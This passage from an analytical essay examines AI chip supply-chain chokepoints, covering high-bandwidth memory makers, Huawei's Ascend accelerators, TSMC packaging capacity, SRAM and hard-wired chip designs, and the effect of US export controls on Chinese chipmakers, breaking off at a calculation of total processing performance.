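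The shares can change quickly. 박 reports that SK Hynix had 64 percent a year earlier and Samsung 15 percent. Samsung more than doubled its share partly by building HBM4 from a newer generation of DRAM than its rivals used. But Samsung was already one of the world's largest memory makers, so its recovery is weak evidence of how fast a newcomer could enter the market.

The most serious newcomer is CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, which had 10 percent of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, summarises an October Reuters report that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E met specifications, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's memory performed closer to SK Hynix's older HBM3 than to its HBM3E. One of Reuters' sources expected limited production within two months, and EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E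 Production* (2026) reported in December that it had begun. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* had said earlier that CXMT was already making small quantities, though these may have been the samples it sent to Chinese chip designers. In late November, Downing (2026), in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, wrote that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

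If these yields describe finished stacks of eight layers, SK Hynix succeeds with about 96 percent of layers and CXMT with 82 to 86 percent. To match SK Hynix, CXMT would have to raise its success rate per layer by only 10 to 14 percentage points, but until then it needs 2 to 3.5 times as many wafers to make the same number of stacks.

The slower speed matters less. A stack of HBM3 delivers 819 gigabytes per second, so eight of them would run the 70-gigabyte model at up to 94 tokens per second for one user, rather than 137. An accelerator with CXMT's memory would still be useful and far faster than a server with ordinary memory.

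CXMT also plans to grow. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Epoch AI, estimates that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and that the ratio will fall to 11 in 2028. The forecast assumes that CXMT's yields improve and its expansion stays on schedule. Even if the forecast is somewhat optimistic, the memory chokepoint looks likely to weaken within years, while the estimates for Chinese EUV machines run well into the 2030s.

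### Huawei's own-brand memory

Huawei says it developed the memory in both versions of its Ascend 950, HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) notes that Huawei has not disclosed where or how either is made.

According to Tom's Hardware, the 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, and the 950DT has 144 gigabytes at 4 terabytes per second. On the 70-gigabyte model, these speeds limit the chips to 23 and 57 tokens per second for one user. The limit for a Blackwell GPU, whose eight memory stacks run at a total of 8 terabytes per second, is 114.

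Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably doesn't use real HBM. In a picture that appears to show the chip, the memory is too far from the processor for HBM, and CXMT was already making large quantities of a cheaper, slower memory similar to the kind in phones. Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill, where slow memory matters less. Epoch AI expects the 950DT to use HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC, plus some smuggled in despite American export controls.

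The "own-brand" label is therefore weak evidence that Huawei has escaped the memory chokepoint. Huawei's approach does show that a good designer can reduce its need for HBM by assigning the two phases of inference to different chips. Epoch AI estimates that half of the 1.5 million Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026 will be 950PRs.

### Joining the memory to the logic

Eight HBM3E stacks need more than 8,000 data wires to the processor, and eight HBM4 stacks need more than 16,000. Circuit boards can't carry that many wires so close together. In TSMC's CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), the processor and the memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon that usually contains only dense copper wiring. TSMC attaches the chips to a wafer of interposers, cuts the wafer apart and mounts each piece on a base that connects to the circuit board. The base and the interposer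 have to hold everything flat, even though the parts expand by different amounts as they heat up.

A packaging fault is expensive because it ruins a working processor and eight working memory stacks. TSMC's packaging yields now exceed 98 percent, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*. Epoch AI assumes a yield of 80 percent for Huawei's chips. If that is right, Huawei loses one package in five, along with the memory inside, which is its scarcest component.

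TSMC can't keep up with demand for its CoWoS packaging. In July 2026, its chairman called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Capacity was still short in September, when Nvidia and Apple dominated TSMC's advanced production and packaging (Chen 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). In October, Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20% (*TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*).

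TSMC plans to double its packaging capacity, from about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). But it also plans to raise the maximum package size from 5.5 times the area of the largest printable chip in 2026 to 14 times in 2028, according to Epoch AI. Ignoring waste at the edge, a wafer fits about 15 of the smaller packages or about six of the larger ones. If every customer moved to the largest size, TSMC would produce fewer packages in 2028 than in 2026 despite using twice as many wafers, though each package would hold more computing power.

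AsiaAI.FYI reports that Nvidia and the cloud companies are turning to Amkor, an American packaging firm, and UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that specialises in older processes. Intel offers EMIB, which uses small silicon bridges under the edges of the chips instead of one large interposer. Packaging tools take at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen (2026), *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. That is a long wait for customers who need capacity soon, but short compared with the decades it took to develop EUV machines.

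Packaging is also one of the steps in chipmaking where China is stronger. Chip companies have sent assembly work to Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades, and the Chinese memory maker YMTC already bonds wafers copper to copper to make its flash memory. Epoch AI finds that China can still buy many of the tools needed for such bonding. TSMC's 90 percent share of advanced packaging therefore overstates how long the chokepoint would hold against a large country. It better reflects how hard it would be for a company with a good accelerator design to get it packaged this year.

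### Keeping the model on the chip

The most direct way to avoid both HBM and advanced packaging is to store the model's weights on the logic chip. Chips already contain small amounts of SRAM, a fast memory built from transistors. SRAM sits beside the arithmetic units, so thousands of units can read from it at the same time. However, it takes up more space than DRAM, because an SRAM cell usually needs six transistors to store one bit, while a DRAM cell needs one transistor and a capacitor.

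Two American start-ups, Groq and Cerebras, built accelerators this way. Groq's first chip came from GlobalFoundries' 14 nm process and has 230 megabytes of SRAM. Cerebras makes a single processor from almost an entire wafer. Its third version, the WSE-3, uses TSMC's 5 nm process and has 44 gigabytes. For the 70-gigabyte model:

Cerebras: 70 ÷ 44 ≈ 1.6, so two wafer-sized chips

Groq: 70 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 304.3, so 305 chips

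Willison (2024) reported that Cerebras ran Llama 3.1 70B, a freely downloadable model with 70 billion weights, at 450 tokens per second. That is more than three times the 137 tokens per second that eight HBM3E stacks allow for one user when each weight is stored in one byte.

This speed comes with less memory capacity. Two Cerebras chips have 18 gigabytes left after loading the model, enough for nine users with two gigabytes each. A B200 has room for 61 such users, and its logic takes up about 1/32 of a wafer. Ma and Patterson call designs that rely only on SRAM "insufficient" because language models soon outgrew the memory on the chips. Both companies later added external DRAM.

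Groq's chip was a commercial AI accelerator made without HBM, advanced packaging or EUV light, so it avoided three chokepoints. At about 72 chips per wafer, the chips to hold one copy of the 70-gigabyte model take up just over four wafers. A plant that makes 40,000 wafers a month could produce enough chips for about 9,500 copies if every chip worked. A country with large 14 nm factories could run a useful service this way. However, Groq chose Samsung's 4 nm process for its next generation, which suggests that the old process was a handicap even for a design that depends so little on advanced manufacturing.

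### Wiring the model into the chip

Taalas, a Canadian start-up, goes further by building the weights into the circuits. Its first chip, the HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights. TSMC makes the chip on its 6 nm process, fitting 53 billion transistors into 815 square millimetres. Taalas says it produces more than 17,000 tokens per second for one user. Because the weights never move, the memory ceiling doesn't apply to them. SRAM on the chip holds each user's intermediate results and any small adjustments to the model, according to The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*.

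The HC1 has fewer than seven transistors per weight, including those that do the multiplying. SRAM would need 48 just to store an eight-bit weight. At the HC1's density, a model with 70 billion weights would take nine chips, or about a seventh of a wafer. Taalas hasn't built a chip for a model that large. Its next chip, the HC2, is meant for models with about 20 billion weights.

The obvious drawback is that a finished chip runs only one model. Taalas has tried to make replacement cheap by changing only two of the chip's more than 100 layers from one model to the next, and the company says it can make a chip for a new model in about two months, according to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026). Even so, a company that bought thousands of the chips would have to replace them to move to a better model.

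Models made of many specialised parts raise another difficulty for hard-wired chips. The parts that a token doesn't use occupy logic silicon that is idle most of the time, whereas in HBM they would occupy fairly cheap storage. At the HC1's density, Kimi K3, with its 2.8 trillion weights, would need 350 chips.

Notebookcheck aptly compares the HC1 with the chips that replaced GPUs in cryptocurrency mining. Like a bitcoin chip, the HC1 performs a single fixed calculation and needs no outside memory. It probably fits the argument from simple chips better than any other AI chip so far. Older factories might also be able to make chips like it. Nvidia's V100, a 12 nm chip of the same size, has 21 billion transistors, so a 12 nm version of the HC1 would need about two and a half times as much silicon. A 70-billion-weight model would then take about 22 chips, roughly a third of a wafer.

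That estimate counts only transistors, and an old factory would cause other problems. Spare cores can't make up for defects in a hard-wired chip, because each part holds particular weights. A factory with many defects would produce few working chips this large, unless the designers find another way to repair them or the model tolerates the errors.

### Why training gains much less

A hard-wired chip can't train its model, because training changes the weights at every step. On-chip memory can hold changing weights, but training needs much more space than inference. A common training method stores two running averages for every weight as well as the weight itself. At four bytes per number, the 70-billion-weight model needs 840 gigabytes, which would take 20 Cerebras chips or more than 3,600 Groq chips. The chips would also have to store results for the backward pass. Cerebras sells its machines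 for training, but it keeps the weights in separate memory units and streams them to the wafer.

Training also benefits less from fast memory. It processes many tokens at once, as prefill does, so arithmetic limits its speed more often than memory does. Designers of training chips therefore do better to use silicon for arithmetic, which favours advanced process nodes. By the same reasoning, a country short of HBM could probably train with slower, cheaper memory and lose less speed than it would when answering users. The chips would still need large amounts of that memory, and the backward pass would strain it more than prefill does.

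### Trading memory for logic wafers

Designs that run a trained model without HBM avoid the memory bottleneck, but they mostly need more logic silicon instead. The table shows what one copy of a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would require if every chip worked. The Taalas row assumes the density and precision of the company's first chip.

| Chip | Process | Where the weights are | Chips | Logic wafers |
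|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 4 nm class | HBM3E | 1 | about 1/32 |
| Taalas HC1 | 6 nm | In the circuits | 9 | about 1/7 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 5 nm | On-chip SRAM | 2 | 2 |
| Groq, first generation | 14 nm | On-chip SRAM | 305 | about 4 |

Better performance makes up for some of the extra silicon, since these chips answer each user much faster and also do arithmetic with the additional area. A company with millions of users would compare output per wafer, and the gap would be smaller on that measure. But the cost of entry is higher, and two of the three alternatives depend on TSMC's advanced processes, so anyone who loses access to TSMC would lose them too.

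Epoch AI finds no sign in Huawei's plans through 2029 that the company intends to give up fast memory, though replacing HBM with SRAM might look attractive because Huawei is short of HBM. A large switch to SRAM would soon use up China's small capacity for advanced logic.

The leading American chipmakers treat these designs as complements to GPUs. Nvidia reportedly paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology, the basis of the chip it sells alongside Rubin. In August 2026, AMD agreed to buy Taalas, whose chips it plans to combine with its own GPUs. AMD also has a partnership with Cerebras, according to *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격* (권, 2026). AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, still expects GPUs to keep most of the market because they can run new models as they appear.

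Memory makers have their own way to stretch the supply of HBM. High-bandwidth flash replaces the DRAM in a stack with flash memory, the kind that stores files in phones. *SlipStream* (2026) reports that it holds 16 times as much as HBM and reads at a similar speed, but writes 100 to 1,000 times more slowly. Slow writing matters little for a model's weights, which a chip loads once and then only reads. With the weights in flash and each user's intermediate results still in HBM, one accelerator could hold a much larger model. But SK Hynix is helping SanDisk, the American company that first proposed the technology, develop it, and the stacks would still need advanced packaging.

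## China as the test case

China is the closest thing to a test of the argument that the simplicity of AI chips undermines control of the supply chain. More than ten Chinese companies design AI accelerators. Since 2019, the United States and its allies have gradually cut them off from foreign foundries, chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory. If being able to design a chip were enough to get it made, these companies should have been able to replace Nvidia's chips easily.

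China is an imperfect test case because the export controls had gaps. In October 2022, the United States restricted chips according to their processing power and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia's GPUs contain tiny fuses for switching off faulty parts. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Nvidia blew some of these fuses on its A100 to slow the links, then legally sold it in China as the A800. The United States closed that gap a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, with low processing power but fast memory, and sold it in China until April 2025.

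ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought 1.5 million H20s and nearly 240,000 A800s and H800s, the latter a close variant of the H100. Chinese AI companies could therefore buy American chips for most of the period and had little reason to struggle with domestic ones. The effect of losing a foundry is easier to see because Huawei lost its foundry in 2020, before the rules on Nvidia's chips existed.

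### A forecast from 2020

Gullett and Bleykhman were writing just after that, in October 2020, when they predicted that low-cost ASICs could raise China's share of the AI chip market, partly because China already had some factories for older process nodes. But the Chinese data-centre chips they listed came from foreign foundries:

| Chip | Designer | Process | Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 | Huawei | 7 nm | TSMC |
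| CloudBlazer T11 | Enflame | 12 nm | GlobalFoundries |
| Hanguang 800 | Alibaba | 12 nm | Samsung |
| Kunlun | Baidu | 14 nm | Samsung |
| MLU270 | Cambricon | 16 nm | TSMC |

They did not identify a single AI chip, of any kind, that came from a factory in China.

The earlier forecast got the direction right. Before the controls, Nvidia supplied about 90 percent of China's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reports a TrendForce forecast that Chinese companies will have 79 percent of the country's AI server market in 2026.

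Cheap chips from old factories had little to do with it, though. Huawei makes its newest accelerators on SMIC's best process, and Cambricon's newest chip carries 196 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Gullett and Bleykhman also worried that Chinese chipmakers had too few customers, but by 2026 the chipmakers did not have enough chips to meet demand.

### Huawei loses its foundry

Huawei released the Ascend 910 in August 2019. According to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*, it had one die (a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer) for computing, another for connections, and four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei rated it at 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Gullett and Bleykhman suspected an error in the data because the figure was so far above those for comparable American chips. The figure was probably right, since Nvidia rated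 its A100, which TSMC made on a 7 nm process a year later, at 624 trillion.

Huawei's timing was also good, because China's leaders had ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to stop using foreign technology within three years. CSIS judges that Huawei was ready to challenge Nvidia seriously in China. But the United States had put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts what companies may supply to it, and in 2020 the United States extended the restrictions to chips that foreign foundries made with American technology. TSMC stopped making the Ascend, Huawei couldn't meet demand, and Nvidia benefited.

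Huawei still had its designers, its money and a government that wanted its chips, but ChinaTalk dates production of its next important model, the Ascend 910B, from early 2024. By ChinaTalk's conversion, a 910B does roughly 670 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about a third as many as an H100. That is only 30 percent more than Huawei's 2019 chip. Over the same period, Nvidia went from the V100 to the H100, which is about eight times as fast.

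Huawei's output then rose quickly, to about 800,000 chips in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. But many of the parts came from abroad. TechInsights opened several samples of the Ascend 910C, which joins two 910B dies in one package. It concluded that TSMC had made the dies and also found parts from the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

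Once Huawei had to rely more on SMIC, its dies got smaller. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the Ascend 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them because too many large ones made by SMIC would have been defective. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the 950 has less processing power than the 910C by Huawei's own figures, and companies seldom choose to follow their best chip with a weaker one. Huawei nearly matched Nvidia when both could use TSMC, but seven years later its newest chip was about half as fast as an Nvidia GPU from 2022.

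### Sophgo and the matching die

Huawei's chips contain TSMC dies even though TSMC was not allowed to supply Huawei. The best-known explanation involves Sophgo, an AI chip company that Micree Zhan, a co-founder of the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain, started in April 2019. Jon Peddie Research puts Zhan's stake at about 22 percent and notes that Sophgo used a Bitmain email address when it wrote to an American regulator in 2023.

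In October 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC, the Taipei Times (2024) reported. The design matched one that Sophgo had ordered, and TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and said it had sent TSMC a detailed report to prove it, according to Asia Times. Reuters could not establish how the die had reached Huawei.

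Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC made nearly three million dies matching Sophgo's order, and that they probably ended up with Huawei, according to The Japan Times (2025). Government officials gave CSIS a lower figure of more than two million. CSIS describes the buyers as shell companies working for Huawei.

In January 2025, the United States added Sophgo and its affiliates, 14 companies in China and two in Singapore, to the Entity List. The stated reason was their contribution to developing advanced chips (Federal Register, 2025), which is broader than the accusation about Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, also tightened the rules for foundries by creating a list of approved chip designers and requiring more reporting on new customers who might pass chips on.

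TSMC also faced an investigation. In April 2025, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle. CSIS thought the new rules would probably keep Huawei from using TSMC, but warned that an approved designer might be tempted to order chips on Huawei's behalf, or that Huawei might try the same scheme at Samsung or Intel.

In early 2025, CSIS estimated that SMIC was producing about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, with about 16 fully working Ascend dies on each. At that rate, SMIC would have needed more than nine months of its entire 7 nm production to make three million dies.

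The TSMC dies might even account for every Ascend of that generation. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Each 910C needs two dies, and industry sources told CSIS that about a quarter of them fail in packaging:

600,000 + (2 × 650,000 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 2.3 million dies

SMIC did make some Ascend dies, so Huawei probably has TSMC dies left over or lost more of them than assumed here. Still, the surge in Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 is weak evidence of what Chinese factories can do.

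Sophgo, which has roots in bitcoin mining, did move into AI chips, as the argument from simple chips would predict. But if the allegation is true, Huawei needed Sophgo as a customer that TSMC was willing to serve. It did not need Sophgo's engineers, because the die was the one in Huawei's own product. The foundry control failed because TSMC did not know who its customer really was until a private company examined the chip under a microscope.

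### From dies to memory

By 2026, memory had become a tighter limit than logic. The United States restricted sales of advanced HBM to China in December 2024, but the plan had leaked to Bloomberg that August. Chinese companies used the months in between to stock up, and Epoch AI puts their stockpile at more than 10 million stacks. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026, and divides Huawei's output for that year by where the memory comes from:

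| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips would use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI says the mix is uncertain because it infers which chips Huawei builds from the memory Huawei can get.

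A rough check suggests that logic is less scarce. The 950s in the table need about 2.1 million dies of 400 square millimetres, and about 143 fit on a wafer. At the defect densities that analysts' estimates imply for SMIC, between 23 and 45 percent of the dies would work. Huawei would need roughly 3,000 to 5,500 wafers a month, well below the upper limit of about 20,000 that Nikkei's sources gave for all of China in early 2026. Phones and other products also use this capacity, but there seems to be room for more accelerators.

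SemiAnalysis was even more confident about logic. It estimated SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, more than twice the Nikkei figure, and thought China was on track to make all the computing dies it needed.

Smuggling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would help Huawei but leave it far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output of computing power would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers could supply it in 2028, which would cost more than $40 billion, its output would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

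### China's chip designers

Huawei is the largest of many Chinese companies that design AI chips. Alibaba designs accelerators through its subsidiary T-Head and Baidu through Kunlunxin. Cambricon, Hygon, MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX, Moore Threads, Enflame and Biren mainly sell their chips to other companies. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* gives figures for 2025, when the Chinese market was about four million accelerators. The table also includes ChinaTalk's estimates of each Chinese company's total sales to date, with computing power given in H100 equivalents.

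| Company | Chips sold in China in 2025 | Market share in 2025 | Total chips to date | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | 55.0% | | |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20.3% | 1,250,000 | 701,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 6.6% | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| AMD | 160,000 | 4.0% | | |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 2.9% | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 2.9% | 170,000 | 44,000 |
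| Hygon | 83,000 | 2.1% | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| MetaX | 66,000 | 1.7% | 25,000 | 6,100 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 49,000 | 1.2% | 53,000 | 9,600 |
| Enflame | | | 80,000 | 15,000 |
| Moore Threads | | | 25,000 | 3,800 |
| Biren | | | 12,000 | 2,300 |

The two sets of figures don't match perfectly. MetaX seems to have sold more chips in 2025 than in its whole history, because ChinaTalk's numbers for the smallest companies stop around the middle of that year.

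Chip design has spread in China, as the argument from simple chips predicts, but nine of the ten Chinese companies in the table together account for less than a quarter of the computing power. The average T-Head chip has about 15 percent of an H100's peak speed, and the average Kunlunxin chip about 13 percent.

Estimates of Nvidia's current share in China vary widely. The investment bank Bernstein put it at 66 percent in 2024 and 40 percent in 2025, and expected 8 percent in 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2026 that it was zero. TrendForce forecast in June that Chinese chip suppliers would have 56 percent of the AI server market in 2026, Chinese internet companies' own chips 23 percent and foreign chips 21 percent. By August, it expected Chinese accelerators to take 90 percent.

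Chinese companies' share of the Chinese market can rise even as the total number of chips sold there falls. These companies sold about 1.64 million accelerators in 2025, based on the figures in the table plus a few smaller firms. TrendForce expects shipments of their high-end chips to grow by more than 83 percent in 2026. If all their shipments grew at that rate, they would sell about 3 million. If that were 90 percent of the market, the whole market would be about 3.3 million chips, down from 4 million.

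### How much computing power China has

Published estimates of China's computing power range from a few percent of the American total to about a third. They differ mostly because they count different things. The Council on Foreign Relations and Epoch AI compare one year of Huawei's output with one year of Nvidia's. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, forecasts shipments by every Chinese company. ChinaTalk and CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* add up the chips China has already obtained, including foreign ones.

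| Estimate | Method | Result | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations, for 2026 | Assumed chip numbers multiplied by published speeds | Huawei makes under 3% of Nvidia's computing power | About 4% if Huawei makes twice as many chips |
| Epoch AI, for 2026 | Memory available to Huawei, converted into chips | Huawei makes under 4% | Up to 6% |
| DIGITIMES, for 2026 | Forecast of shipments | 2.1 million Chinese chips, about 13% of the world market | None given |
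| ChinaTalk, total so far | Count of every source of chips, with simulations for smuggling and rentals | Equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, about 14% of the world total | 1.8 to 4.8 million |
| CSIS, end of 2025 | Count of accelerators, whatever their speed | 4.6 million in China, 14.3 million in the United States | None given |

The CSIS count makes China look strongest because it treats all chips alike. Its total for China includes about 1.9 million of the weaker accelerators Nvidia makes for the Chinese market, such as the H20, which can do only about 15 percent as much arithmetic per second as an H100. DIGITIMES also counts chips rather than computing power.

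ChinaTalk's total, equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s, is the most useful for judging what Chinese AI companies can do. Chinese-made chips supply 904,000 of these (90 percent range 560,000 to 1.1 million). Legally imported chips add about 460,000 and smuggled ones about 452,000, though the smuggled total could be anywhere from 190,000 to 1.3 million. The largest source, at about a million, is chips in data centres outside China that Chinese companies rent over the internet. So about two-thirds of the computing power China can use still comes from foreign chips. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, also came to about 2.8 million.

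Outsiders have underestimated Huawei before. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, and people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. The Council on Foreign Relations used 800,000 as an extreme case, but Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. Foreign dies and memory explain much of why the forecasts were too low, and even in the extreme case Huawei would have made only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Still, the error is a good reason not to treat the upper ends of these ranges as firm limits.

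### Higher prices

In September 2026, Chinese AI chipmakers sharply raised their prices. Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) quotes three people familiar with the matter. Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for an Ascend 950DT card, up 20 to 50 percent from two months earlier, depending on the contract. Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip, the 690, by 20 to 30 percent, and MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had raised prices by similar amounts. Older chips also became more expensive, with the Ascend 910C rising from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000.

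The sources blamed memory. Since the December 2024 controls, Chinese companies have increasingly bought high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on the grey market, typically for several times what buyers elsewhere pay.

The increase cancels much of Huawei's advantage on price. Epoch AI had assumed that a 950DT would cost about $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300. At that price, both chips would offer the same memory speed per dollar:

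Ascend 950DT: 4,000 gigabytes per second ÷ $20,000 = 0.2

Nvidia B300: 8,000 gigabytes per second ÷ $40,000 = 0.2

At $37,000, the Ascend gets about 0.11. Of course, a Chinese company that can't buy a B300 will pay the higher price anyway.

Cambricon's sales also seem to depend more on supply than demand. Buyers agreed to discuss a chip that Cambricon had not formally launched, at a price that had risen by a fifth or more in two months. *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*, an article on the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), cites the brokerage Guohai Securities as saying that the 690 has been in mass production since early 2026 and carries 196 gigabytes of HBM. That is about a third more memory than a 950DT has. Cambricon said it had not announced any price increase and could not predict future prices.

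Cambricon also has to compete with Huawei for memory and manufacturing capacity. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026. CSIS's industry sources said that Huawei had the most influence over SMIC and could limit how much of SMIC's capacity went to rivals.

Other designers are shifting their limited supply of chips to the most important uses. Iluvatar CoreX doubled its planned 2026 deliveries to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to 100,000 chips, partly by giving up GPUs it had meant to use itself, according to one of Reuters' sources.

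### Training on Chinese chips

Running a finished model on Chinese chips is now routine, but training one is harder. In the best-known failure, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI.

A shortage of chips was probably not the reason. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million H800 chip-hours. If a 910C trains at 60 percent of the speed of an H100, the ratio DeepSeek reportedly measured when running models, V3 would take about 4.6 million chip-hours, or about a month on 6,000 chips. R2 probably needed more computing, but Huawei was making hundreds of thousands of chips a year.

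Software and reliability are better explanations. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that even Huawei's employees found CANN, the company's counterpart to CUDA, "difficult and unstable to use". A chip investor in Beijing told the newspaper that the hard part was getting the chips to work together in a cluster. Clever chip design does little to fix either problem.

Huawei has had more success with its own models. In May 2025, it reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 Ascends. The chips reached 30 percent of their peak speed, which is less than a well-run Nvidia cluster achieves but was enough to complete the training. It helped that Huawei's engineers knew the hardware and could change the model to suit it.

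Other companies have followed. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), from Hugging Face, which hosts freely downloadable AI models, reported that some Chinese models were starting to be trained on domestic chips. *Huawei AI Chips*, from the consultancy ChoZan, says the speech-technology company iFlytek, the image-recognition company SenseTime and the phone operator China Mobile train models on Huawei's Ascend chips, but gives no details of the models. Meituan's trillion-weight model is still the largest claimed to have been trained on domestic chips.

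These cases show that a large model can be trained on Chinese chips, but Epoch AI notes that Chinese AI companies still prefer Nvidia hardware when they can get it. That preference matters less than it used to, since more of the world's AI computing now goes to running models, known as inference. In early 2025, Barclays estimated that inference would make up 70 percent of demand by 2026. DeepSeek runs its R1 and V4 models on Ascend chips, according to ChoZan.

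### Did the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

People who think the controls backfired point to Nvidia's lost customers. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to The Next Web. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the collapse of the company's market share in China a "horrible outcome" for the United States, because it frees Chinese developers from their dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software. Huang has an obvious interest in selling to China, but his argument is plausible. When AI companies have to use Huawei's Ascend chips, they find faults in Huawei's software and help to fix them, as Nvidia's customers did for CUDA. Hugging Face also finds that Chinese chip production sped up as the controls tightened.

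China was already trying to replace foreign chips before the American controls. It set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and in 2015 set a target of meeting 80 percent of domestic demand by 2030, according to Gullett and Bleykhman. The government has itself also pushed foreign chips out of the market. Tom's Hardware attributes the shift toward Chinese accelerators to both Beijing's mandates and American controls. So it is hard to tell how much of their growth the controls caused.

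Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, by contrast, argues that Huawei's record is evidence that the controls work. American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, mainly, McGuire says, because the Chinese companies can't get enough chips. When the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025, McGuire calculated that three million of them would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically in a year until 2028 or 2029. But Nvidia officially shipped no new accelerators to China in the first half of 2026.

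The two sides are partly talking about different controls. A ban on selling Nvidia's chips gives Chinese designers customers they would otherwise have to win. Restrictions on foundries, chipmaking tools and memory limit how many chips those designers can deliver. Huawei's experience in 2020 is the best evidence on these supply restrictions, because the company already had a competitive chip, a government eager to buy it and no help from a ban on Nvidia's sales. Losing access to TSMC set it back by years. CSIS thinks it plausible that Ascend chips would already be widely used in China without the controls.

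The sales ban probably sped up the switch to Chinese chips, but mostly by taking away the alternative. Chinese companies are buying Ascends at rising prices and still can't get enough of them.

It is less clear how long the supply limits will last. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China makes 18 times as much HBM at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, at most about a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. That would still be 14 to 20 times Huawei's 2026 output, and enough to train and run many models.

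## What easy design does to each kind of control

If any competent team could design an accelerator, some controls would become much weaker and others would barely change. In China, controls on foundries held back chip designers far more than limits on selling finished chips did.

### Limits on selling finished chips

The United States sets its limits with a figure called total processing performance (TPP). It is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on. For Nvidia's H100:

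1,000 × 16 = 16,000

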